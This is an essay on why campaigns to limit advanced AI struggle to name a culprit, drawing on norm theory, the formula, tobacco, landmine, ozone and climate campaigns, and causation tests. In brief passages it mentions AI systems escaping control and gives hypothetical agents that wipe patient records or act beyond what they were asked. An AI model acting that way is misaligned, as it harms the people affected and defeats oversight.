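# Who is to blame for an AI catastrophe? Diffuse causation and the missing culprit in campaigns to limit advanced AI

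## Why norm campaigns look for a culprit

A norm campaign is an organised international effort to make a practice count as wrong, so that states and companies give it up. The best-known campaigns opposed slavery, torture and landmines. Since about 2023, a number of scientists, activists and politicians have wanted a similar norm against building certain highly advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, either at all or for now. Earlier campaigners could usually point to someone who had done wrong, but people who warn of an AI catastrophe often cannot. In many of their accounts, the harm comes from competition between companies, the work of many developers at once, or behaviour that no engineer designed. Some political scientists hold that lacking a culprit weakens a campaign, and if they are right, better evidence of danger will not solve this problem for advocates of limits on AI.

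The usual definition of a norm comes from Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, who in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) called it a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. The word "appropriate" distinguishes norms from habits. Most governments borrow money, but borrowing is only a habit, because a government that stopped would not have done anything wrong. When someone breaches a norm, others disapprove and the violator feels some need to explain.

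Finnemore and Sikkink describe three stages in the life of a norm. In the first, norm entrepreneurs, the people or groups who start and drive a campaign, try to win over a critical mass of states. After a tipping point, which rarely comes before about a third of states have adopted the norm, the others follow quickly, often because they want to be seen as respectable members of international society. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it. Advocates of limits on AI are still in the first stage, where success depends almost entirely on persuasion.

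A frontier company is one that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human approval, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes, or contributes heavily to, harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets a much lower threshold of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage. Campaigners for international limits mostly have harm on the larger scale in mind.

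*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, 2023) describes four possible routes to an AI catastrophe. Malicious use is the only one with an obvious culprit. The other three are an AI race, accidents inside organisations, and AI systems that escape control.

### The claim about short causal chains

The argument that campaigns need someone to blame goes back to *Activists beyond Borders* (1998), Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's study of networks of activists from different countries. Keck and Sikkink found that these networks had organised most effectively around legal equality of opportunity and around bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially when the harm had "a short and clear causal chain (or story) assigning responsibility". They argued more broadly that activists can tackle a problem if they can trace it to the deliberate acts of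 identifiable people, but have much more trouble with problems whose causes are "irredeemably structural", meaning that the harm arises from how a whole economy or society works.

Their reasons partly concern what audiences will believe. If a man applies electric shocks to a prisoner, nobody needs the connection explained. Blaming the generals above him requires a longer causal chain, but most people accept it because they know that soldiers follow orders. Keck and Sikkink contrast two international lenders, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Activists persuaded many people that the Bank was responsible for the damage done by dams and roads it had directly funded. They had less success blaming the Fund for hunger and food riots in countries that took its loans, because several decisions by other parties came between the loans and the riots, and the negotiations took place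 in private.

Another reason is that a campaign across borders has to persuade people who share few political beliefs. *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics* (Price, 2003), a review of seven books on cross-border activism, quotes Keck and Sikkink's view that bodily harm and legal equality touch on experiences that "transcend a specific cultural or political context". It is harder to persuade people across cultures with an argument about the structure of world trade.

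Activists also look for a culprit because of the tactics available to them. They rarely command armies or large budgets, so they rely on information, persuasion, shaming and boycotts. Price points out that shaming and boycotts are forms of coercion, meant to make it more damaging for the target to carry on, so they require a target with something to lose. One of the most consistent findings in the books he reviews is that pressure on a state works when some of its leaders care about the country's reputation. Keck and Sikkink found much the same for companies whose sales depend on their reputation. These tactics are poorly suited to a market or an arms race, which has no leaders to shame.

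Keck and Sikkink thought activist networks could still make progress on structural problems, and that their real creativity lay in finding a part of such a problem that fits a story about deliberate acts. "Violence against women" covers only part of what feminists mean by patriarchy, but that part includes acts, people who commit them and officials who look away. On this view, AI campaigners have an opening if they can find such a part within the larger danger.

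The claim rests on comparisons among a modest number of campaigns on human rights, the environment and violence against women, with some nineteenth- and early twentieth-century forerunners. It describes what successful campaigns often had in common, not a law. Price reports a frequent complaint that scholars in this field study admirable campaigns and skip the failures. He does not find the complaint damning, and he credits Keck and Sikkink in particular with having looked at failures, but he grants that nobody has compared successes and failures as systematically as one could want.

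Other conditions also affect whether a campaign succeeds. According to the studies in Price's review, new norms do better when activists can connect them to norms that people already accept, and when organised groups inside the target country take up the cause. It also helps to have favourable governments in power. Several campaigns of the 1990s succeeded while left-of-centre parties governed much of the West. A campaign that lacks any of these advantages can fail even with a perfect culprit, and it is unclear whether a campaign needs such a culprit to succeed. Price praises Matthew Evangelista's book on the Soviet and Western scientists who pressed for arms control during the cold war. Those scientists influenced policy in the middle of an arms race, largely through their expertise and patient access to leaders.

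Campaigning has also changed since 1998. *Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy* (Hall, Reiners and colleagues, 2025) describes human rights advocates who now spend less effort on governments and more on the independent experts who interpret United Nations treaties. These advocates work through informal contacts and do little public campaigning. The experts can probably follow a long causal chain that a mass audience would not. But the paper also describes digital campaign groups that test messages on their members and keep the popular ones, and that process is unlikely to favour complicated stories. The claim about short chains is likely to hold best for campaigns that need mass public support, and a campaign to restrain the world's most valuable companies may well need it.

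Treating the short chain as a property of the issue also overlooks that activists build these chains. People came to see a heavy smoker's cancer as something a company had done only after many others had worked to establish it. A clear story about who is responsible may therefore be as much the result of a good campaign as the reason for its success.

### Four kinds of causal story

In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989, reprinted 2022), the political scientist Deborah Stone argued that people put up with a bad condition for as long as they see it as fate. In her view, it becomes a political problem when someone tells a convincing story in which human action caused it and could end it. Stone called these accounts causal stories. By identifying a cause, a causal story also identifies who must answer for the harm.

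Stone sorted them by whether someone guided the action, meaning they chose it with a purpose, and whether anyone intended the consequence. The answers give four types, each shown here with an everyday example and an AI example.

| | Intended consequence | Unintended consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Guided action | Intentional cause. A landlord cuts off the heating to drive out a tenant. A terrorist group uses an AI model to plan the poisoning of a city's water. | Inadvertent cause. A law meant to raise reading and maths scores squeezes art and history out of schools. A company trains a chatbot to please its users, and it ends up encouraging some of them in delusions. |
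| Unguided action | Mechanical cause. A clerk refuses a benefit because the rulebook leaves no choice. An armed drone fires on everything that matches the profile its owner loaded. | Accidental cause. A hurricane floods a town. An AI agent sent to tidy a hospital's computers wipes the patient records, and nobody could have seen it coming. |

The mechanical type is the least intuitive. It covers agents that carry out somebody else's will without exercising their own. The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* quotes Stone's description of things "designed, programmed, or trained by humans" to produce certain results, which fits an AI system that works as planned. But Stone listed machines that run amok under accidental causes, along with the weather. On her scheme, then, the AI disaster that people fear most starts out as an accident that is nobody's fault.

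The boundaries between the types are unclear, and people with something at stake exploit that. In 2018 Hawaii sent its residents a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. *Developing Causal Stories* classifies the episode under mechanical causes, although human error set it off and nobody intended the panic. Officials blamed the slow correction on a flaw in the alert system, which was more comfortable to explain than a mistake by their staff.

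Stone saw this kind of contest as a normal part of politics. The accused do best when a harm is seen as an accident, because then nobody is to blame, and their accusers do best when it is seen as intended, because that leaves little to discuss except the remedy. The inadvertent and mechanical stories are fallback positions. A company that can no longer call a harm an accident will say that it meant well and did not foresee the result, and its critics will answer that it was careless or knew what would happen.

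Campaigns usually argue that a harm was intentional by showing that the people responsible knew about it. *Developing Causal Stories* gives cigarette manufacturers as an example of intentional cause, because they went on selling after they had evidence of the harm. The companies wanted sales, not cancers. But once they knew that their sales would cause cancers, critics could say they had accepted them, and few listeners cared about the difference between accepting a harm and wanting it. Stone noted that critics can use statistics to make the same argument about harms that look random. If a manufacturer can predict how many people a product will kill, the total is a calculated risk even though each death may be bad luck. Executives who say in public that their own technology might end in disaster expose themselves to this argument, even if they cannot say how the disaster would happen.

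Naming a culprit gives campaigners practical advantages that calling the harm an accident does not. In Stone's account, a causal story that names an agent shows the public who has to stop, pay or face punishment. It gives authority to whoever offers to fix the problem, and it helps people who had not thought of themselves as a group discover that the same actor has harmed them all. It can also challenge an arrangement that had seemed natural.

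Explanations that point to complex systems also do little for a norm campaign. Stone had in mind work such as Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which traced disasters in nuclear plants and similar installations to small failures that combined in ways no operator could foresee. She objected to how such explanations function in politics but did not call them false, and social scientists often have good grounds for preferring them. If no one controls the whole system, no one seems responsible for what it does, so the complex story has the same political effect as the accidental one. It also offers no single place to intervene. This is awkward for AI campaigners, because the account of the danger that many experts find most accurate may also move people least.

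Campaigns cannot simply substitute a better villain, though, because rival parties contest causal stories. Stone identified science and the courts as the sites of much of that contest. If an accusation fails under expert questioning, the campaign can lose its credibility.

### What makes someone a culprit

A culprit in the full sense is an identifiable person, company or state that meets five conditions, which an accuser has to establish. These conditions are close to the ones that moral philosophers and courts ordinarily place on blame.

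1. Act. The actor did some specific thing, such as opening a valve or releasing a model. Being large, rich or disliked does not count.
2. Contribution. The act helped to bring about the harm. It need not have been the only cause, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how to measure a small share.
3. Knowledge. The actor knew of the danger, or should have known. Someone who took care not to find out does not escape.
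4. Control. The actor could have done otherwise. A driver whose brakes fail without warning could not.
5. No excuse. Nothing about the situation, such as a threat or an emergency, makes it unfair to hold the act against the actor.

Intention is deliberately not one of the five conditions. A factory owner who carelessly lets solvent run into a river meets all five without wishing anyone harm. A culprit can fall into Stone's inadvertent category as well as his intentional one, as long as the inadvertence was blameworthy. This standard is easier to meet than the one Keck and Sikkink had in mind when they wrote of deliberate acts. The difference matters for AI because hardly anyone accuses the companies of wanting a catastrophe.

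The conditions are also hard to meet because the accuser must establish all of them, while the accused needs to refute only one. A torturer caught in the act can't dispute any of them, and a hurricane doesn't meet even the first. Most public controversies fall somewhere between these cases, and a well-advised defendant will put all its effort into contesting the weakest condition.

In the usual stories of AI catastrophe, blame can be challenged on several grounds. Many developers contribute to the same advance by publishing methods, copying one another's products and hiring one another's staff, so it may be impossible to say whose act made the difference, and the condition of contribution is hard to meet. Developers are also in a race, or believe they are, so a company can say that stopping would only hand the lead to someone less careful. This is an attempt at an excuse, and sometimes also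 a claim that the company had no real choice. The systems also act in ways that their makers did not plan and cannot always predict, which puts both the makers' knowledge and their control in doubt.

In the harder cases, all of this happens together. One company rushes to train a model because a rival is about to release its own. A second company adapts the model into an agent, and a third deploys it on its own network. Months later, the agent does something that none of the three asked for or tested for.

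## How earlier campaigns found a culprit or did without one

Several earlier campaigns began with harms that were almost as hard to blame on anyone as an accident spread across three AI companies. They offer a rough test of the claim that a campaign needs a culprit. If one won a strong international rule without blaming anyone, a culprit isn't necessary, and if another failed despite having a culprit, a culprit isn't enough. The campaigns over infant formula, tobacco, landmines and the ozone layer are useful to compare because activists and governments handled blame differently in each. Many other factors shaped the outcomes, such as the money at stake and the available alternatives, so these four cases can disprove the claim that every campaign needs a culprit but can't measure how much having one helps.

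### Infant formula and one company's marketing

In the early 1970s, doctors in poor countries were warning that bottle-fed babies died more often than breastfed ones. The causal chain was long. A company advertised its formula or gave a new mother free samples, and her milk dried up while she used them. She then had to buy formula she couldn't afford, so she diluted it, often with dirty water, and the baby died of diarrhoea or malnutrition. Other people played a part at nearly every step, including the hospitals that handed out the samples and the governments that failed to supply clean water. Marketing was also not the only explanation for bottle-feeding. *Nestlé: The Infant Formula Controversy*, a McGraw Hill case study for business students, notes that many poor women bottle-fed because their work in fields or factories did not permit breastfeeding.

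Campaigners shortened the causal chain by concentrating on its first link. In 1974 the British charity War on Want published a pamphlet called *The Baby Killer*, and a Swiss group published a translation titled *Nestlé Kills Babies*. Nestlé sued for libel. In 1976 a court in Bern found the title defamatory, because the company had not killed anyone under criminal law, and fined the activists 300 francs each. But the judge also told Nestlé to change its advertising fundamentally. Of the five conditions for a culprit, the activists had made their case for the act but not for the contribution.

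That loss did them little damage. In 1977 American activists began a boycott of Nestlé. Its competitors had similar practices, but Nestlé was the largest seller and had the most famous name. The company didn't sell formula in the United States, so the activists boycotted its chocolate and coffee instead. At a Senate hearing the next year, Edward Kennedy asked a Nestlé executive whether the company had a responsibility to find out how people used its product where the water was unsafe. The executive replied that it could not have that responsibility. To anyone who thought a seller of baby food did have it, this answer was close to an admission that the company should have known.

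According to WABA, an alliance of breastfeeding campaigners, Nestlé's managers offered governments a code written by the manufacturers' own council, hoping to weaken support for a stricter one. An international meeting in Geneva in 1979 rejected the industry's code and asked the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF to draft another, which the World Health Assembly adopted in 1981 by 118 votes to 1. Although the accusation had been against one company, under the code every manufacturer should stop advertising to the public and giving samples to mothers, though the code is not legally binding.

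The campaign had other advantages besides having someone to blame. In *Codes of Conduct for Transnational Corporations*, Sikkink (1986) considered the circumstances unusually favourable, citing a high level of agreement among experts as well as the activists' skill. Even so, nobody had a good estimate of the deaths until much later. In a 2018 working paper, Jesse Anttila-Hughes and colleagues matched Nestlé's annual reports to 2.48 million births in 46 countries. They found that the arrival of formula raised infant mortality by 9.4 deaths per 1,000 births among mothers without clean water, and estimated that it caused about 66,000 deaths in 1981. Their method measures the effect of formula being on sale, so it doesn't separate the effect of the marketing from that of the product.

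### What the tobacco documents added

Scientists had established by the mid-1960s that smoking causes lung cancer, but American cigarette manufacturers avoided legal blame for another thirty years. Their best defence was that smokers chose to smoke. In 1988 a New Jersey jury found Rose Cipollone, who had died of lung cancer after four decades of smoking, 80 per cent responsible and the manufacturer Liggett 20 per cent. The jury awarded her husband damages on a separate ground, but an appeals court overturned the award. From the first lawsuits in 1954 until the mid-1990s, no smoker collected damages.

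New evidence then emerged about what the companies had known. In 1994 an anonymous sender posted some 4,000 pages of internal papers from the manufacturer Brown & Williamson to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. In a 1963 memo, the company's chief lawyer had written that it was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". Weeks before the papers arrived, the heads of seven tobacco companies had told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The memo showed that Brown & Williamson had known in 1963 that nicotine was addictive. It also undermined the argument that smokers chose to smoke, since addiction leaves them less of a choice.

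Beginning with Mississippi in 1994, American states found another way around that argument. They sued for what they themselves had spent on treating sick smokers, so the companies could not argue that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke. Minnesota's lawsuit forced the companies to release tens of millions of pages of documents. In 1998 the manufacturers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, and the states did not have to show which company's cigarettes had caused which person's cancer.

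In 2000 a committee of experts used the documents to show that the tobacco companies had worked for years, often in secret, to weaken the WHO's efforts against smoking. Governments adopted a binding tobacco treaty in 2003, and one of its articles requires them to protect health policy from the industry's interests. Few treaties treat a legal industry so openly as an opponent. The treaty still allows companies to sell cigarettes, and most of its provisions concern taxes, advertising, warnings and smoke in public places.

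*Making Knowledge Legitimate* (Chorev and Andia, 2017) compares three campaigns that lobbied the WHO and accused multinational companies of harmful marketing. The tobacco campaign won a treaty, the infant formula campaign won a voluntary code, and the campaign against pharmaceutical companies' marketing of medicines failed. Chorev and Andia conclude that existing theories of why activist campaigns succeed do not explain these results. This is a reason for caution about attributing the difference between the tobacco treaty and the formula code to proof of guilty knowledge. Having a corporate culprit can't explain the different results either, since all three campaigns had one.

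### Landmines and the stigma on a weapon

An antipersonnel mine kills or injures whoever steps on it, sometimes decades after a war. The physical causal chain is very short, and the victims suffer the kind of bodily harm that, according to Keck and Sikkink, helps campaigns win support across borders. But there is often nobody to blame. Maps of minefields go missing, armies dissolve, and the soldier who buried the mine may have been defending a village.

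The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which six organisations founded in 1992, mostly targeted the weapon itself. Price (1998), in *Reversing the Gun Sights*, studied the campaign as a hard case because activists rarely teach states what their security interests are. He showed how campaigners tied mines to rules that governments already accepted, above all the duty to spare civilians, and to the old disgust at chemical weapons. Critics had previously carried the burden of proof, but as the stigma grew, governments that wanted to keep their mines had to defend them in public. In 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a study of 26 conflicts that concluded mines had seldom made much military difference. This finding weakened the excuse of military necessity for every army without accusing any of them.

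In 1997 Human Rights Watch named 47 American companies that had helped to make landmines or their parts, and 17 of them promised to stop. But this was a minor part of the campaign, and the treaty that 122 states signed in Ottawa that December does not allocate blame for past injuries. Each member must give up using, making and stockpiling mines, and must clear the mined land it controls, whoever laid the mines. Philosophers call this kind of duty forward-looking responsibility, because a state has it whether or not it is to blame for the harm so far.

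The campaign against landmines found its culprits only after the ban existed, when activists could shame governments that refused to join it or broke it. Price, in his later review of the field, cites research on Japan, where concern about the country's reputation helped persuade the government to join. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and Price wondered whether treaties without the great powers might be hollow victories. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave because they wanted mines available against Russia, which had never given them up. Governments apparently give less weight to the stigma on a weapon when they expect an enemy to use it anyway.

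### The ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The cause was spread across hundreds of millions of people who owned a fridge or a can of deodorant, and the harm would be extra skin cancers that no doctor could trace to CFCs, let alone to a particular producer.

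By contrast, few companies made CFCs. The American company DuPont made roughly a quarter of the world's supply. Before 1974 it had a complete excuse, because everyone thought CFCs were unusually safe. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if reputable evidence showed a danger to health, and then spent years disputing the evidence.

In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet established what was causing the hole in the ozone layer that a British team had reported over Antarctica in 1985. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later described the treaty as a precaution based on theory, against damage that nobody had yet measured. The treaty limits what each country may produce and consume, but it doesn't assign blame. Under a fund created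 in 1990, rich countries paid poorer ones to switch to other chemicals, which implicitly reflected the rich countries' greater responsibility for the problem.

Blame did play a small part, helping to hold DuPont to a promise half a year after the treaty. In February 1988 three American senators reminded the company of that promise. Its chairman refused to act on it, but in March an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was already thinning, and within days DuPont announced that it would give up CFCs altogether.

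Thirty years later, violations of the treaty had a clear culprit. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Matthew Rigby and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2019 that at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase came from eastern China, mostly from two provinces, and the emissions soon fell. Investigators had found Chinese factories using the gas to make insulating foam. Each did no more harm than a factory using the gas legally in 1980, but could now be blamed for breaking the ban.

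The ozone treaty is strong evidence that states can restrict a dangerous technology without having someone to blame. It is weaker evidence that campaigns can do the same, because scientists and diplomats largely brought the treaty about and never needed mass public anger. Manufacturers also expected to sell the substitutes, so they gave up less than an accused company usually would.

### Building a culprit out of emissions

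Climate change had a longer causal chain than landmine injuries and involved a larger industry than CFCs. Everyone who drives, heats a home or eats beef contributes to it, and for years governments counted emissions by country. Richard Heede, an independent researcher in the United States, counted them by producer. In *Tracing Anthropogenic Carbon Dioxide and Methane Emissions to Fossil Fuel and Cement Producers* (2014), he compiled figures on the historical output of 90 coal, oil, gas and cement producers, which he called "carbon majors".

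For each company and year, Heede took the quantity of fuel extracted, subtracted the part that ends up in products such as plastics and asphalt, and multiplied the rest by the carbon dioxide each unit gives off when burned. A million barrels of oil come to roughly 400,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. He then added emissions from the company's own operations, including methane leaks. When one firm had bought another, he counted the acquired firm's past emissions as the buyer's.

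The 90 producers accounted for 63 per cent of all industrial carbon dioxide and methane emitted between 1751 and 2010. Chevron had the largest share of any company at 3.5 per cent, followed by ExxonMobil at 3.2 and Saudi Aramco at just under that. Half of the industrial emissions came after 1986, when a large oil company could hardly plead ignorance. That defence became weaker still in 2023, when Geoffrey Supran and colleagues reported in *Science* that between 63 and 83 per cent of the warming projections by ExxonMobil's own scientists, going back to 1977, had proved accurate.

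Heede's figures show who extracted the carbon, but not whether the emissions should be assigned to the extractors. About nine-tenths of the emissions in his accounts came from customers burning the fuel. An accountant could just as correctly assign the same tonne to the power station, the household that used the electricity or the country where both stood. The list is also less dominated by private companies than the publicity implied. State-owned companies and government-run industries accounted for about two-thirds of the total, and the largest single entry was the Soviet Union, which no longer exists.

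Two 2025 papers in *Nature* extended the causal chain from producers to damage. In *Carbon Majors and the Scientific Case for Climate Liability*, Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin ran a simple climate model with all historical emissions, then again without one company's emissions. They used the difference in global temperature to calculate how much hotter the company's emissions had made the five hottest days of the year in each region, and used past economic data to estimate how much income that extra heat had cost. They put the losses from Chevron's emissions at between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion from 1991 to 2020, and the losses from the emissions of 111 producers together at about $28 trillion.

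Yann Quilcaille and colleagues, in *Systematic Attribution of Heatwaves to the Emissions of Carbon Majors*, examined 213 heatwaves between 2000 and 2023. About a quarter of them would have been virtually impossible without climate change. They attribute roughly half of the increase in the heatwaves' intensity since the late nineteenth century to the emissions of 180 producers. The smallest producer's emissions were enough to make possible 16 heatwaves that would have been virtually impossible in a preindustrial climate, and the largest producer's were enough for 53.

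These papers greatly weaken the defence that one producer's share is too small to matter, though climate models cannot determine whether a company had an excuse. The papers rely on Heede's decision to assign a fuel's emissions to whoever extracted it. They also assume, as a convention rather than a forecast, that if a company had left its oil in the ground, nobody else would have pumped more to replace it. Callahan and Mankin's dollar range is wide because the economics is much less certain than the physics.

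A German court has come closest to putting such a share to legal use. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, lives in the Peruvian city of Huaraz, below a lake swollen by a melting glacier. In 2015 he sued the German power company RWE. Heede had attributed 0.47 per cent of historical industrial emissions to RWE, so Lliuya asked the company to pay the same share of the cost of protecting the city from a flood, or about 17,000 euros.

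The appeal court in Hamm dismissed his claim in May 2025, after its judges had visited Huaraz and considered expert evidence on the lake. The court put the chance that a flood would reach his house within 30 years at about one per cent, and expected any such flood to be too shallow to do serious damage. But the judges rejected most of RWE's objections of principle. They held that a large emitter could be liable to somebody on another continent, even if it had permits from the German authorities and there were countless other emitters. They thought that a company in RWE's position could have foreseen the danger from about the mid-1960s.

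Campaigners called this a breakthrough, and in some respects it was, because a senior court had taken seriously the idea that a polluter could pay in proportion to its tiny share of emissions. But the court's remarks on liability did not decide the case, so other courts need not follow them. The court found no real threat to the house, so it never tested whether RWE's emissions had raised the risk from the lake. The rule Lliuya relied on protects property against interference and does not require fault. RWE could therefore have lost without being a culprit in the full sense, because Lliuya did not have to prove what the company knew or that it had no excuse.

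The effort has taken more than a decade and has made some of the world's largest companies plausible defendants. So far it has not produced an international rule on the scale of the tobacco treaty. In 2025 no treaty yet limited how much coal, oil or gas anyone may extract.

### How people respond to named and unnamed wrongdoers

Experiments on punishment might explain why activists work so hard to name someone responsible for a harm. In the usual starting point, *The Devil You Know* (Small and Loewenstein, 2005), participants could share money with a group, which benefited everyone, or keep it for themselves. Those who shared could then spend some of their own money to reduce the earnings of someone who hadn't. This person had already been identified for some participants but not yet for others, and the identification revealed nothing meaningful about who it was. People still punished the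 identified wrongdoer more heavily, and the anger they reported accounted for the difference.

Later results are mixed. Blanke and Twardawski's *The Influence of Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment* lists several studies that found the reverse. In one, people wanted milder penalties for identified offenders than for anonymous ones. In another, they were more lenient towards identified people who had littered or broken a contract. In a third, on accusations of sexual harassment, participants judged an identified man more favourably and were less willing to see him disciplined or charged.

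Blanke and Twardawski think the results may depend on whether the punisher is a victim or a bystander. Small and Loewenstein's punishers had lost money to the person they were punishing, whereas most of the people in the contrary studies were bystanders. Blanke and Twardawski propose that learning who did it makes a victim angrier but leads a bystander to see the culprit as a person with reasons. To test this, they designed an experiment in which participants imagine being either the victim of a pickpocket or an onlooker. Conry-Murray (2024), in *Punishing Offenders*, approved the plan for a scheme that reviews studies before data collection, and no results appear to have come out since.

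If the pattern is real, it is awkward for cross-border campaigns, because most of the people they need to persuade are bystanders, and a culprit's name and face could make bystanders more forgiving. The successful campaigns mainly accused companies, which give onlookers less to sympathise with. That may be relevant, but these experiments were about individuals and can't confirm it.

Support has also weakened for the better-known finding that people give more to an identified victim than to an anonymous one. Blanke and Twardawski cite several failed replications and a 2024 re-analysis of the pooled studies, which found strong evidence of no average effect. *The Influence of Identifiability and Singularity in Moral Decision Making* (2015) had already reported that identifying a single recipient of a vaccine made no difference or reduced people's willingness to help in two of three experiments.

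Research on wrongdoing by groups is more useful for the problem of diffuse harm. In *Diffusion of Punishment in Collective Norm Violations*, Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues (2022) asked 1,002 people to punish individuals who had caused a death alone or with others. Participants punished each member of a group less than a lone offender, apparently because they thought each had contributed less to the death. The difference was much smaller for acts that disgust people but harm nobody, such as eating human flesh. Two further experiments, with 752 and 479 participants, supported this. These findings fit the landmine campaign rather well, because the number of people involved matters less if people come to regard an act as wrong in itself.

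In the first experiment in *Why We Sometimes Punish the Innocent* (2018), participants supported punishment most when the target was a single wrongdoer, less when it was a tight-knit group, and least when it was a loose group. The comparison between the lone wrongdoer and the groups is imperfect because each group contained two offenders. Still, campaigners might find it easier to blame a few firms that visibly belong together than a scattered profession.

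Other psychologists have suggested that audiences will find a culprit by themselves. Kurt Gray and colleagues argue that people understand wrongdoing as involving someone who acts and someone who suffers, and tend to supply whichever is missing. Gray and Daniel Wegner tested this in *Blaming God for Our Pain* (2010) with a story about a family whose picnic in a valley was flooded. In some versions the family drowned, and in others only their lunch was ruined. Half of the participants were also told that a malicious dam worker had caused the flood. People were most inclined to attribute the outcome to God when the family died and there was no dam worker to blame. Across American states, belief in God also correlated with an index of suffering, at about 0.7, but the states differ in poverty, history and much else.

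Ethnographic records from 114 societies offer similar evidence. Joshua Conrad Jackson, Gray and colleagues reported in 2023 that people in these societies invoked spirits and gods more often to explain storms and disease than murder and war, which usually have an obvious human agent. However, Edward Royzman and Samuel Borislow (2022) described plainly harmful acts that many participants did not consider wrong, so suffering does not automatically lead people to look for a wrongdoer.

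Even if Gray is right, the habit is of limited use to a campaign. People who feel that someone must be behind a disaster may blame God, a foreign enemy or a secret plot, which would not help to secure a treaty. Activists would still have to connect the feeling to an actor who had really contributed, as the tobacco litigators and Heede did.

### How much of the claim survives

Campaigns don't always need a culprit to succeed. States agreed to phase down CFCs without blaming anyone, and the campaign to ban landmines depended more on condemning the weapon than on condemning its users. Naming a culprit doesn't guarantee success either, since the campaign over medicines accused powerful companies of something specific and still failed.

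A narrower version holds up better. Campaigners seem to need a culprit most when the product is legal and profitable and its makers intend to fight for it. Public health arguments alone would not have made the tobacco companies pay 206 billion dollars. Accusing the makers keeps supporters angry, gives courts a defendant and makes the industry's experts less believable. But this claim rests on only four or five well-known campaigns, most of which succeeded.

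Keck and Sikkink's phrase combines a short causal chain with an identifiable culprit, but each of these cases has only one of the two. A mine causes injury through a short chain, with no person to blame, while Chevron is an identifiable company at the end of a very long chain. The short chain has the better record of producing a treaty, so an AI campaign that can point to a specific dangerous act may do better than one that can only point to a disliked company.

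Timing is a harder problem for AI campaigners. Tobacco, infant formula and landmines had already killed large numbers of people when the campaigns against them took off, and the climate researchers were counting past emissions and heatwaves. Opponents of advanced AI want a limit before a catastrophe, when there is no harm to attribute to anyone. Among these cases, only the ozone treaty came before the damage was clear. Its negotiators had one family of chemicals to restrict, few producers, and a theory they could use to predict what would happen if they did nothing.

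## Cause, contribution and blame when many people act

Suppose five companies release similar AI models in the same month, and a disaster follows that any one of the models would have caused by itself. If a campaigner accuses all five, each company can truthfully reply that the disaster would have happened without its model. If that is a good defence, nobody is to blame. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have argued over puzzles like this for decades, mostly using examples about firing squads, elections and poisoned tea.

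The companies could give the same reply in a second version of the story, which is a simple case of diffuse causation. All five companies release a model, and the disaster requires at least three models acting together. No single model is sufficient to cause it, and none is necessary, because any three of the other four would be enough.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Someone who calls a company responsible for a disaster may mean that it caused the disaster, contributed to it, is culpable for it or is liable for it. In everyday speech, the cause of a harm is the main thing that brought it about, and a contribution is anything that helped bring it about. But legal and philosophical tests usually count every genuine contribution as a cause. Culpability also requires fault. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg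 in treating blame as causation plus faulty conduct. Liability is a legal status that allows a court to make someone pay, stop what they are doing or accept a punishment.

An actor can have some of these kinds of responsibility without the others. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) discusses a child who plays with the trigger of a gun and kills his father. The child caused the death but is not to blame, because he had no idea what would happen. An assassin whose gun jams is culpable but has caused no death. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) points out that the law can hold someone responsible for another's conduct even if they did nothing to cause it, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake. It also distinguishes role responsibility, the duties that come with a job. A safety engineer who skips a required test has failed in that role even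 if the test would have found nothing.

### From the but-for test to the NESS test

Lawyers usually begin with the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test works well when a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug, but it fails when each of several causes would have been enough to produce the harm. If two strangers shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, he would still have died if only one of them had fired, so by this test neither killed him.

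The but-for test fails in the same way, on a larger scale, in elections. In Chockler and Halpern's example, eleven people choose between two candidates. If the winner gets six votes to five, each of the six votes counts as a cause under the test, because switching any one of them would have changed the result. If the winner gets all eleven votes, switching one would not change the result, so the test implies that nobody's vote caused the victory.

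The but-for test also fails when one cause takes effect before another that would have had the same result. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers, so under the but-for test Suzy didn't cause it to break, even though she did. A company is in Suzy's position if its model causes a disaster a week before a rival's model would have.

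The usual repair is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré first described it, and Richard Wright developed it in detail. Under this test, an act caused a harm if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the harm but would not have been enough without the act. For the two gunmen, the set can include one shot and the ordinary facts about bullets and bodies but leave out the other shot, so each shot is a cause.

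In the three-model disaster, any one company's release is enough to cause the disaster when combined with two of the others, but those two alone are not enough. That company therefore contributed, and the same reasoning applies to all five. It does not extend to the whole industry. A sixth company that released only a spelling checker would not have contributed, because adding its product to a group of releases that could not cause the disaster would never make that group sufficient.

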